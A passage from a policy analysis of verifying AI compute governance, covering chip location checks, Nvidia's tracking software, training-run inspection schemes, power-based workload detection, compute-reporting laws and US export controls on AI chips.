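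CSET prefers a central network of landmarks, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. Avellar also recommends using pings first and sending people only when something looks wrong.

CSET would let companies choose among qualifying methods during a trial period. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, could then decide whether to require a particular one. CSET also wants a single organisation to know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. Without that record, a regulator could learn that a chip was in Jakarta but not know whether it was supposed to be there. A BIS-certified third party would run the servers, so that a company would not be checking chips it had an interest in selling.

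Feldgoise and colleagues expect such a system to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but they say the amount of smuggling it would deter is unknowable. They also write that location verification has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention and reduce its net value. These include its poor precision and its inability to identify the person using the chip, who may be renting it from another continent.

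Transformer reports that smuggling typically happens in transit, but Avellar notes that pings offer little visibility during shipping and storage. A chip in a crate has no power or network connection, so the first sign of a theft may be that the chip never starts responding to pings.

A chip that doesn't respond to a location check may have gone to China, or it may be broken, switched off, in a warehouse or running in a secure facility with no internet connection. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund suggests on-site audits for disconnected facilities. If even a few per cent of chips don't respond, they could be enough for a hidden training run, so investigators would have to account for most of them before ruling one out.

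Pings would not cover Huawei's chips or those already smuggled into China, so they are mainly useful for chips that Nvidia and other foreign suppliers have not yet sold, or whose owners cooperate. BIS would also need staff to follow up on the leads. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, which Avellar says would not fully close its resource gap.

### Stolen keys and hardware fingerprints

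A timed reply shows the distance to the machine that holds the secret key. If somebody copied the key, an ordinary computer in Malaysia could answer the landmark while the chip worked in China, and the landmark would correctly measure the distance to that computer instead of to the chip.

James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is very small, inside the silicon and hard to remove. Extracting it would require highly specialised tools. If each chip has its own key, a smuggler would also have to repeat the work for every chip, which could make a large operation slow and expensive. A flaw that exposed many keys at once would be much worse. IAPS thinks that combining pings with a central chip register would make large-scale cheating impractical for most groups other than states. That would help with export enforcement, but less with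 an international agreement in which the suspected cheat is a state.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by its hardware instead of a stored key, which an intruder could copy. The verifier would record characteristics of the individual chip and look for the same "fingerprint" in later checks. Their prototype recognised the same chips with "up to 100%" accuracy in "small-scale tests".

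That is a promising first result, but a global system would have to distinguish millions of chips, many of them the same model. If it wrongly rejected one chip in a thousand, checking a million chips once would produce 1,000 false alarms. The fingerprint would also have to stay recognisable as chips aged and ran at different temperatures. And the verifier would have to tie the fingerprint closely to the timed reply, or an owner might use a nearby computer to pass the timing test and a distant chip to supply the fingerprint.

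### Nvidia's own software

In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a product that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the product uses communication delays and server telemetry, the routine data that machines send about their own operation, to assess whether chips are at authorised sites.

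On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers can use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. Earlier that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* covered a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners.

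Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. This is a much larger test than the H100 demonstrations, but it still covers only a small fraction of the number of chips Nvidia ships in a quarter. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not announced when the new requirement starts, which chip models it covers or what happens to a company that refuses.

The signed identity check in Fleet Intelligence reportedly works only on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. This is probably a limit of the product and not of the method, since developers have demonstrated signed, timed replies on the older H100. The check still leaves out some of the chips smugglers have been selling.

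Nvidia's system also differs from CSET's proposal in who controls it. Nvidia supplies the software and the customer runs it, and Nvidia has not said whether BIS will receive any data outside an audit. This arrangement may help an honest cloud company detect theft by its own customers or staff, but a company involved in smuggling would have more opportunity to interfere with the system than if an independent party ran it.

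Nvidia now sells chips with a form of location checking, which settles one part of the argument about feasibility. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill on location checks, says company representatives privately told him they could meet its technical requirements, while their industry association called these "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays his account from *MIT Technology Review* and adds that, according to Foster, they never put this in writing.

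### The backdoor dispute

Proposals to track chips have led to suspicion that the United States could spy on foreign customers or shut down their machines. In 2025, Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia replied that its products contained no backdoors (hidden ways into a system) or "kill switches" that could turn them off remotely, and argued that adding either would be a bad idea. Transformer interprets the company's concern as partly commercial, because foreign customers who distrust American chips may buy elsewhere.

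The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that a chip can report its location without revealing its data, accepting commands to change its work or shutting down in the wrong country. The chip signs a number it receives and sends it back. The owner could control the software and see what it does, and the messages could use channels that Nvidia already provides for checking a chip's identity. The group adds that operators already collect each chip's temperature and power use, which can reveal more about a customer's business than a position accurate to 50 miles.

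This convincingly answers the claim that a ping is itself a backdoor or a kill switch, but it answers two related concerns less completely. One is that any software that responds to outside messages can have bugs that an intruder might exploit. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (November 2026) is subtitled "Building an Attack Surface"; an attack surface is all the points at which an intruder could try to get in. Publishing the code and keeping it separate from the customer's work would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

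The other concern is that a government might later attach penalties to the location report. IAPS itself discusses "region locking", which would disable a chip or slow its connections to other chips if nobody could verify where it was. This would need more engineering and, presumably, a new legal mandate. A ping only reports location, but a foreign buyer has to trust that the design will stay that way, and may worry that accepting location reports makes it easier to add restrictions later.

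Location checks might also make American chips easier to buy. AI Frontiers suggests they could reassure officials who would otherwise block sales to countries with a high risk of smuggling. A cloud company in such a country might be able to get the chips only if their location can be verified.

### What a location does not reveal

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told AI Frontiers that a ping would reveal "nothing about what's going on inside the chip". That is the main attraction for customers, but it also limits the ping's use to anyone who wants to oversee dual-use foundation models, mainly because a chip could send the same signed reply whether it was training a model, answering a student's questions or doing nothing.

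Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore. It might be running regional services for an American company, or it might be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Its location would be the same in both cases. The article rejects location tracking for this reason, which goes too far, because a regulator who knows the chip is in Singapore can at least ask the operator about its customers. But the regulator would then be relying on the operator's answer, which the location data could not confirm.

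IAPS suggests that finding many chips in one area could alert regulators to a possible large training run and give a rough idea of its size. But within the 20-mile margin, 30,000 chips might form one cluster or belong to thirty unrelated companies. Even if a register showed that all 30,000 were in one building, someone would still have to examine their workloads to learn whether the owner had used them for a large training run.

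## Checking what chips compute

Premise 4 is that inspectors can check how owners use their chips without exposing secrets. Records of who owns chips and where they are do not test this. The evidence on this premise consists mostly of paper designs and experiments on single chips, and nobody has publicly demonstrated a complete system in a large data centre. Later work builds on Shavit's 2023 proposal, which combines a log on each chip, a stored record of each training run, a directory of all chips and random inspections.

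### A log on the chip

During training, each chip holds a share of the model's weights in its memory, and every training step changes them. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware pauses the work at random moments and copies those weights to the owner's storage. It also calculates a short string from the copy, called a hash. The same data always give the same hash, but nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the data or find different data with the same hash.

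The firmware keeps the hash on the chip, or signs it and sends it to a server the inspectors trust. The inspectors can't learn anything about the weights from the hash. But if they later ask to check that snapshot, the owner can't substitute other weights, because only an exact copy of the original will match. The random timing keeps the owner from preparing for a snapshot.

Owners must not be able to replace the firmware with a version that keeps no log. Shavit proposes that chips accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, and that the manufacturer sign only versions that keep the log. Nvidia has used a similar control to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming processors.

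A harder problem is that companies also use AI chips for climate models and other scientific work, and the firmware has no simple way to detect whether a chip is training a neural network. Until researchers solve this, owners would have to leave some chips out of the system, and inspectors could verify only the rest.

### Reproducing the training run

A snapshot of one chip's weights means little by itself, so Shavit requires the owner to keep a "training transcript" containing the code and settings, the training data in the order they were used, and full copies of the weights saved during training. That history determines the weights in a snapshot almost exactly, so following a false transcript should not reproduce them.

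Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original. Inspectors would instead choose some pairs of neighbouring saved copies, W_i and W_(i+k), which are k training steps apart. They would start from W_i, repeat only those k steps, and check that

‖W_(i+k) − W′_(i+k)‖ < ε.

W′_(i+k) is the result of the repeat, the double bars denote the distance between the two sets of weights, and ε is a small tolerance. The check needs a tolerance because hardware introduces tiny differences even when the code and data are identical. For the segment that contains the chip's snapshot, the repeat must also reproduce the snapshot.

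Developers would not hand their data and weights to a regulator, much less to a foreign one. Shavit proposes a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The owner first gives the inspectors only hashes of the transcript, then loads the real files into the cluster. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes, repeats the chosen steps, and checks whether the owner followed the rules, for example by testing the finished model for dangerous skills. It reports only whether the owner passed.

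The main weakness of Shavit's scheme is that its proofs could be forged. The scheme adapts proof of learning, a method that Hengrui Jia and colleagues devised in 2021 so that developers could show they had trained a model. Other researchers have since found ways to fool that method. An owner who wants to hide a forbidden run is harder to guard against than the adversary Jia's team had in mind, because the owner knows the run's true history and might spend more than the training originally cost to disguise it. Shavit leaves finding a provably secure method as an open problem.

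He suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, and that owners record a hash of their data and settings before training starts. Recording a hash in advance does not work as easily for reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of its own training data during training. This gap matters more now than in 2023, because developers have since come to rely on reinforcement learning for much of their progress.

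The transcripts would also be expensive to store, since each full copy of the weights may take terabytes. Shavit thinks companies would accept a 1% increase in training costs much more readily than a 20% increase, but he has no measurement of the actual increase.

### The chip directory and the inspections

Governments would build the directory by tracking chips from the factory onward. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips of the necessary quality. The directory would list each handover from the plant to the chip's final owner, and owners would then report resales and breakages.

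Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips from the directory, either on site or at a neutral place that the owner ships the servers to. They would check each chip's serial number to confirm that the owner still has it, then read the hashes in the chip's log and look for signs of tampering. They don't have to see every chip, because a large run leaves snapshots on thousands of chips and a single snapshot is enough to expose it.

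### How many inspections it would take

Shavit calculates the number of chips to inspect in each period as

s ≥ (log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − q)) × (T_m ÷ T), where q = (H ÷ (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m)).

- s is the number of chips inspected in each period.
- p is the desired probability of catching the run.
- q is the chance that one randomly chosen chip holds evidence.
- H is the size of training run at which the rule applies, in FLOP.
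- a is the number of FLOP one chip can do in a day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the total number of chips.
- f is the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day.
- T_m is the length of an inspection period in days.

H ÷ (a × T) is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in time, and dividing it by C gives the chance that a random chip took part. The last factor in q is the chance that the chip saved at least one snapshot. At 0.1 snapshots a day, a chip saves an average of three a month and has a 95% chance of saving at least one in that time. The chance that s inspections all miss is (1 − q)^s, and the formula keeps this at or below 1 − p.

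Shavit's table gives the number of inspections needed for a 90% chance of detecting a training run of about 10^25 FLOP. An owner with 100,000 H100s would need 771 inspections a year, or about one chip in 130, and a stock of 10 million H100s would need about 77,000. The formula covers only runs of at least twice the legal limit, H, because a snapshot from the first H operations could also have come from a legal run that stopped before exceeding the limit.

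The world now has more chips than that. Take 20 million H100-equivalents, the estimated total sold by the end of 2025, with H = 10^26 and both T and T_m at 30 days. At full speed the run needs about 38,600 chips, so

q = (38,600 ÷ 20,000,000) × 0.95 ≈ 0.0018,

and s comes to about 1,255 chips a month, or 15,000 a year. If sales kept growing at their earlier pace, the stock had reached about 42 million by October 2026. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, which gives these totals:

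| World stock, in H100-equivalents | Inspections a year for runs well above 10^26 FLOP | Inspectors | Inspections a year for runs well above 10^25 FLOP | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 15,000 | 15 | 153,000 | 153 |
| 42 million | 32,000 | 32 | 321,000 | 321 |

These are small numbers for a worldwide system. Shavit compared his own estimate of 232 inspectors with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But the totals leave out the people and computers that would check the transcripts, and nobody has tested the rate of 1,000 chips a year.

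The totals would also grow quickly. If the world's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, inspections for a fixed compute threshold have to grow 2.5-fold too. If the compute needed for a given capability also falls sixfold a year, a government needs 15 times as many inspections each year to keep catching that capability. A force of 32 inspectors would have to grow to 480 after one year and 7,200 after two.

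### What the formula assumes

The most important assumption is that the directory lists every chip. Inspectors cannot sample a chip they don't know about, so a training run that used only unlisted chips would go undetected no matter how many inspections they made. Epoch AI's central estimate of the number of smuggled chips alone is more than ten times the number needed for a 30-day run of 10^26 FLOP.

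The formula also works only if every listed chip keeps a log and inspectors can recognise a false transcript, and neither is true today. Many older chips lack the necessary security features, and Shavit doubts that owners could add them to all of these chips.

Other assumptions matter less. Shavit assumes chips run at full speed with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, a run needs about a quarter more chips, which makes it slightly easier to detect. The totals above already cover companies sharing a run so that each contributes only a few chips, because they treat the whole world as a single owner.

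An owner would also gain little by training on fewer chips for longer, because each chip would face more rounds of inspection. Shavit finds that the chance of detection falls by less than 5% even if the run takes 100 times as long. Spreading the run over more chips makes detection more likely.

### Attestation

Shavit's inspectors visit chips because they do not fully trust what the chips report. Attestation, in which a chip sends a signed message about its identity and software, could replace some of those visits. Nvidia's H100 already has the basic parts, including a key built in at manufacture and a start-up process that accepts only signed firmware. Nvidia designed these parts to reassure cloud customers that nobody could read their data.

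A developer could in principle use the same features to prove that a training run stayed below a compute limit, or that a safety test gave a certain result, without showing anyone the model. Samar Ansari, who also wrote *Beyond Training*, assesses this idea and 19 others in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026). Ansari considers attestation on commercial hardware possible in the near term, but thinks a version strong enough for regulators or treaty partners still needs research.

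One obstacle is that a large training run uses thousands of chips, and the protection would have to cover all of them together. Ansari, citing a 2025 report, writes that the H100's protected mode did not work across several chips at once, though Nvidia had said it would add multi-chip support in a later generation. Another obstacle is that approved software can train an unapproved model, so inspectors would need signed evidence about the data and the model as well as the program. This again requires something like Shavit's transcript.

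### Recognising training from a chip's power use

An inspector might learn enough by checking only whether a chip is training a model or running one. Training loads a chip differently from running a model because only training updates the weights.

Ansari reports that earlier classifiers used data such as power draw and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, when nobody was trying to deceive them. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the readings that chips report about their own operation. Their data covered 93 training workloads, including 59 that the researchers disguised as something else, and their classifier reached 98% accuracy across nine types of chip. But software under the chip owner's control supplies those readings, so a dishonest owner might falsify them.

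A sensor outside the chip avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen. The update to the weights was the clearest sign of training. In both studies, detection stayed high against most attempts at disguise but dropped sharply for some that were new to the classifier.

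Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a detector that learns the pattern of the work the owner has declared and flags anything else, rather than learning what forbidden training looks like. He recorded the supply current of one H200 for 23.4 hours. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training he had hidden by five different methods. When he mixed training into ordinary inference on a test day, it found all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

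The approach depends heavily on the recording of declared work. If the recording leaves out a legitimate task, the detector usually raises constant alarms, so inspectors can see that something is wrong. If it contains training, the detector can miss hidden training without any warning. Kimpson therefore wants inspectors to supervise the recording and regularly test the detector with training they run themselves. The recording also has to cover several days, because a detector that relied on a single session's recording flagged 29% of ordinary text generation on other days.

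Kimpson used one chip and one small model of 168 million parameters. On 30,000 chips, one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 3,400 an hour. Inspectors could probably ignore scattered alarms and investigate only when thousands of chips raised them together for days, as they would during a large training run. Nobody has yet shown that this works in a real data centre. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham used the power draw of an entire facility to detect training hidden within declared inference, but only in simulation.

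Inspectors also learn little from an alarm about what the chip was doing. Kimpson's detector was in alarm for 99.8% of the time that the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. A company that switched to a new scientific program without telling the inspectors would look like one hiding a training run.

### How much work a power meter can rule out

Detecting that training took place is easier than limiting how much. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much hidden work could fit within a given electricity reading. They split the total energy E into three parts:

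E = (r_d × C_d) + (r_h × C_h) + E_0

C_d and C_h are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r_d and r_h are the energy used per operation of each kind, and E_0 covers overheads such as cooling. The meter measures only E. The energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, so the same reading can fit a few operations that each use a lot of energy or many that each use little.

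Kimpson and colleagues calculated from measurements on Nvidia's older A100 that power data alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work. The 116% is a cautious upper limit, but they also found that at least 41% could actually go unnoticed. The limit falls to 5.9% if inspectors can repeat the declared work and the owner accepts further restrictions on how it runs the machine.

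That is a great improvement, and it may be enough in a small data centre, but 5.9% of a large one is still a lot of computing power. If the same share of full-speed capacity could go unnoticed on H100s, an operator could hide 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at a site with about 20,000 of them, or 10^26 at a site with 200,000.

### Recording network traffic

Other designs record the data entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would sit on every link to the outside world and fingerprint the traffic. The device would make it harder to get the results of hidden work out of the building, though it would not directly prevent the work. More devices on the internal network could capture parts of the computation.

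Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, builds a complete system around such devices. Cankaya works at MIRI and has in mind an agreement between rival states, neither of which trusts the other's chips. The system works in four steps:

1. Simple devices copy the traffic to and from the AI servers and calculate hashes of it.
2. The inspecting side receives only the hashes, while the owner keeps the data.
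3. The inspecting side picks some hashes at random, and the owner enters the matching data into an isolated room inside the data centre.
4. Each side's own computers in that room repeat the declared work and check it against the rules. The result leaves the room only if they agree.

Like Shavit's design, Cankaya's uses hashes first and random checks later, but it works with chips that companies have already installed. It would also cover inference, which Shavit mentions only in passing. A government could check that a company was running only approved models, or that nobody was using them for a forbidden purpose.

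Cankaya argues that totals, such as training FLOP or the share of compute spent on training, are too coarse for rules like these, and wants a record that can identify every piece of work. Such a record would be much more intrusive than totals, even if the data never leave the building. The target cost is less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. The paper is a working draft in which Cankaya asks specialists to find mistakes, and some of its questions are basic, such as how much covert computing would matter.

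### Limits on linking chips

A manufacturer could make some uses of its chips difficult instead of checking what the chips have done. One proposal, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security raised in a request for comment, would let a chip communicate quickly only with an approved group of other chips. Connections outside the group would run below 1 gigabyte a second, compared with 900 gigabytes a second for the H100's fast links. Companies could then sell chips that work for ordinary inference but are hard to combine into a training cluster.

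Training methods that need less communication between chips have weakened the case for limiting the speed of that communication. If groups of chips merge their work every four hours, sending 140 gigabytes of weights at 1 gigabyte a second takes 140 seconds, or about 1% of that interval. Ansari rates limits built into the chip as speculative, and notes that nobody has published an estimate of the speed that would block frontier training without harming other large-scale computing.

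### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious proposal for the chip itself is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, from James Petrie and colleagues. As Ansari describes it, a second processor would share a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and monitor all instructions and data entering or leaving the chip. It could count operations, record hashes of the training data and sign statements about them. If somebody opened the enclosure, the processor would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

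A FlexHEG could also help an owner prove that something did not happen, which is the hardest kind of claim to prove, without revealing the model. If the second processor has accounted for everything the chip did in a month, and the owner can explain all of it, there was no time left for a secret training run. The same device could also enforce rules, for example by stopping the chip from working without a current licence, which raises the same concerns about off-switches as simpler proposals.

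Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and support only simpler rules. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much performance is lost when all of a chip's traffic passes through a second processor.

Petrie has also proposed spreading thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. A cheaper option is to use the performance counters that H100s already contain. Ansari considers these the weakest choice against a dishonest owner, because they were designed to help engineers find faults.

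### How ready the methods are

Ansari sorts the 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness and gives some of them more than one rating, depending on the version:

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, recognising training by cooperative customers, physical inspection |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registers, location checks by software, attestation on commercial hardware, recognising training despite attempts at disguise |
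| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Counting operations on the chip, proof of training, FlexHEG claims, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | A concept without a clear way to build it | Consent from several parties before training, limits on linking built into chips |

The mechanisms that governments can use today mostly help a regulator deal with companies that cooperate. A treaty would need mechanisms that let rival states check each other, but these, such as counting operations on the chip and proof of training, are among the least ready. Ansari based the ratings on a review of other people's publications, not on new tests, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The studies of disguised training that appeared from June onwards have begun to fill a gap that Ansari pointed out in April.

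Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would then take another four years to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. They could spread faster, since chips sold in the first nine months of 2026 probably made up about half of the world's AI computing power by October.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, is more optimistic, concluding that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In one approach, they would install single-purpose verification devices in data centres and build a data centre that both sides have verified, where they could run checks on confidential data. This is close to what Shavit and Cankaya propose. Separate devices can monitor existing chips,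 which probably explains much of the difference from Ansari's timetable.

### Auditing company records

Regulators could also start from the records that companies keep. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way for AI companies to show that they have moved computing power away from making models more capable. Each company would log every job on its chips, including the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, the person or program that started the job, and the code and data involved.

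Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs into "capabilities" work and everything else. Capabilities work includes training stronger models, producing data for them and running experiments on better methods. Perhaps every two weeks, the company would publish the totals, along with descriptions of about 30 projects chosen at random from those it had classed as non-capabilities work. An outside auditor would check this information. In one example, a company uses 66% of its compute for capabilities work before it slows down and 20% afterward, when 51% goes to serving customers.

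The scheme needs no new chips, and it counts the thousands of small experiments that a threshold for single training runs would miss. Its main difficulty is drawing the boundary between categories. Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities work is hard to define, and that a company could misclassify some of it without meaning to deceive anyone. They also say that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6% even under heavy pressure to cheat.

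If that means 6% of a company's compute, it is accurate enough to show whether the company has cut its capabilities work from two thirds of its compute to a fifth, but it could not rule out a particular training run. At a company with 500,000 H100-equivalents, 6% is 30,000, which is enough to do a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 50 days, using 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation.

Any such audit needs rules for counting compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that technical ambiguities in existing laws could create loopholes, and proposes seven principles for a common standard. For example, developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and a regulator has to decide whether the larger model's compute counts towards the smaller model's total. Better hardware cannot settle this, because even a perfect count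 of operations doesn't show which model they should count towards.

### Chips in the owner's hands

All of the on-chip methods are vulnerable because the chip's owner has physical access to it. Shavit accepts the general view among hardware security specialists that someone with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's safeguards. Existing protections in commercial AI chips mainly defend cloud customers, and their designers did not expect attacks by the data center's owner.

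Ansari argues that the protection needed depends on who owns the chips. A company that wants to avoid fees or paperwork will usually give up if cheating costs more than complying. A well-funded criminal group can do more, and a state with specialist laboratories can probably defeat the safeguards on any single chip. But a large training run needs thousands of chips, and tampering with each by hand would be slow and expensive. Ansari is more concerned that a state might compromise a chip's design before manufacture, since one flaw would then affect every copy.

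For these reasons, Ansari and Shavit want tampering to leave evidence instead of expecting chips to resist every attempt. Seals and special packaging would show physical interference, and inspectors would look for it on the chips they sample. An owner who had interfered with thousands of chips would then be about as likely to be caught as one who had left the snapshots in place.

Cankaya does not expect seals alone to be enough against a very capable state, and would add cameras, sensors and possibly guards at the monitored data centres. The designs therefore need people on site even when most of the checking is automatic. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as a financial auditor might, but an inspector can do so only if the owner has already agreed to admit inspectors.

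## What laws and export rules based on chips have shown so far

No government yet requires workload checks like those Shavit and Cankaya designed. Existing laws are simpler, and either make developers report how much compute they used or control where companies may sell AI chips. They don't show whether the harder verification methods would work, but they do show how legislators, officials and chipmakers behave once a rule depends on a count of operations or the speed of a chip.

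### Reporting under Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government demand information from industry. Under section 4.2, companies developing dual-use foundation models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their security measures, who held the weights and how the models did in safety tests. Anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. Until Commerce wrote its own definitions, the order set temporary thresholds:

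| Reportable item | Threshold | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations | 29,000 chips for 100 days |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | 29 chips for 100 days |
| A cluster in one data centre with networking above 100 gigabits a second | 10^20 operations a second at full speed | 100,000 chips |

The biological threshold was low enough to affect an ordinary laboratory, since the 29 H100s needed to reach it fit in four servers. It applied to "any model" trained mainly on biological sequences, so it also covered narrow protein-design networks that fell outside the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. It still would not have covered AlphaFold 2, which took under 10^23 operations to train.

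The cluster rule could have given officials a way to check what developers told them about their models, but its threshold was too high. A company with 29,000 H100s could finish a reportable training run in 100 days without owning a reportable cluster, so if it didn't report the run, no cluster report would have revealed it. The order also didn't specify a number format, which left it unclear whether a company had to report a cluster of 50,000 H100s, which reaches the threshold of 10^20 operations a second with 8-bit numbers.

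In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent version. Every quarter, companies would have had to tell BIS, the department's export-control bureau, about any training run above 10^26 operations or any large cluster that they had under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. The proposal raised the networking speed in the cluster definition to 300 gigabits a second. It also excluded speed gains from "sparsity", a shortcut in which chips skip zeros, because manufacturers sometimes use it to quote doubled speeds. BIS expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

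The government never finished the rule. Before President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, it had only used the 1950 law to get some reports from leading developers and tested its questions in a pilot survey. A separate proposal to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those training large models was not finalized either. By outside estimates, the first released model trained with more than 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok 3, which came out in February, a month after the revocation.

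The order shows that a government can write such a rule and get a few large companies to answer questions. It did not last long enough to show whether the answers would have been accurate or what officials would have done with them.

### The thresholds that survive

Three laws now use compute to decide which models need closer attention, or soon will:

| Law | Threshold | Applies from | Main duties |
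|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | August 2025 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |

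California places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York uses the same threshold and has opened registration for developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

A model that reaches the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to pose the risks the law is aimed at. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once the model reaches the threshold, or once it knows the model will, and can argue that the model does not pose those risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The European rule is therefore close to the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommended, and Anthropic now supports the 10^25 figure. The two state thresholds are ten times higher and would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026.

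California counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not compute that a model uses after release.

None of these laws checks the figure against monitored chips. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 do let developers estimate training compute from their hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

But the developer supplies all four numbers. Suppose a company trains a model on 3,500 H100s for 100 days. At 40% utilisation the total is

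3,500 × 100 × 86,400 × 10^15 × 0.40 ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is above the European threshold. At 30% it is about 9.1 × 10^24, which is below. An outsider who knew exactly how many chips the company had and how long it used them could not tell which figure was right. The company's own logs would show it, and the Commission has the power to ask for documents and to evaluate a model itself. Even so, it would first need a reason to look at a company that had reported nothing.

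The surviving laws don't give officials a register of chips, which would help with that first step. With one, they could see that a company owned 3,500 H100s and ask why it had never notified anyone of a large model.

### Export controls since October 2022

American export controls deal with the chips themselves. They began as a way to limit China's military and its AI industry, and BIS has rewritten them several times. Their main measure is a performance score:

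performance score = trillions of operations a second × length of each number in bits

An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 989 by 16 gives a score of roughly 15,800. Including the number of bits prevents a maker from raising or lowering a chip's score merely by quoting its speed for shorter numbers.

The October 2022 rule covered chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 just met both conditions. Within about a month, Nvidia had a version for China, the A800, with the same score but a link speed of 400 gigabytes a second. It later did the same with the H100.

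| Chip | Performance score | Link speed, gigabytes a second | Position under the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 600 | Caught in October 2022 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | Caught in October 2022 |
| A800 | 5,000 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 900 | Allowed until April 2025, then subject to licence |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | Eligible for case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
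| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | Above the January 2026 limits |

The H800's slower links between chips were a smaller handicap than officials had hoped. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which was close to the best American models of late 2024, on 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek's engineers could organise the work around the slower links, so other schemes that rely on limiting connections between chips may also be less effective than intended.

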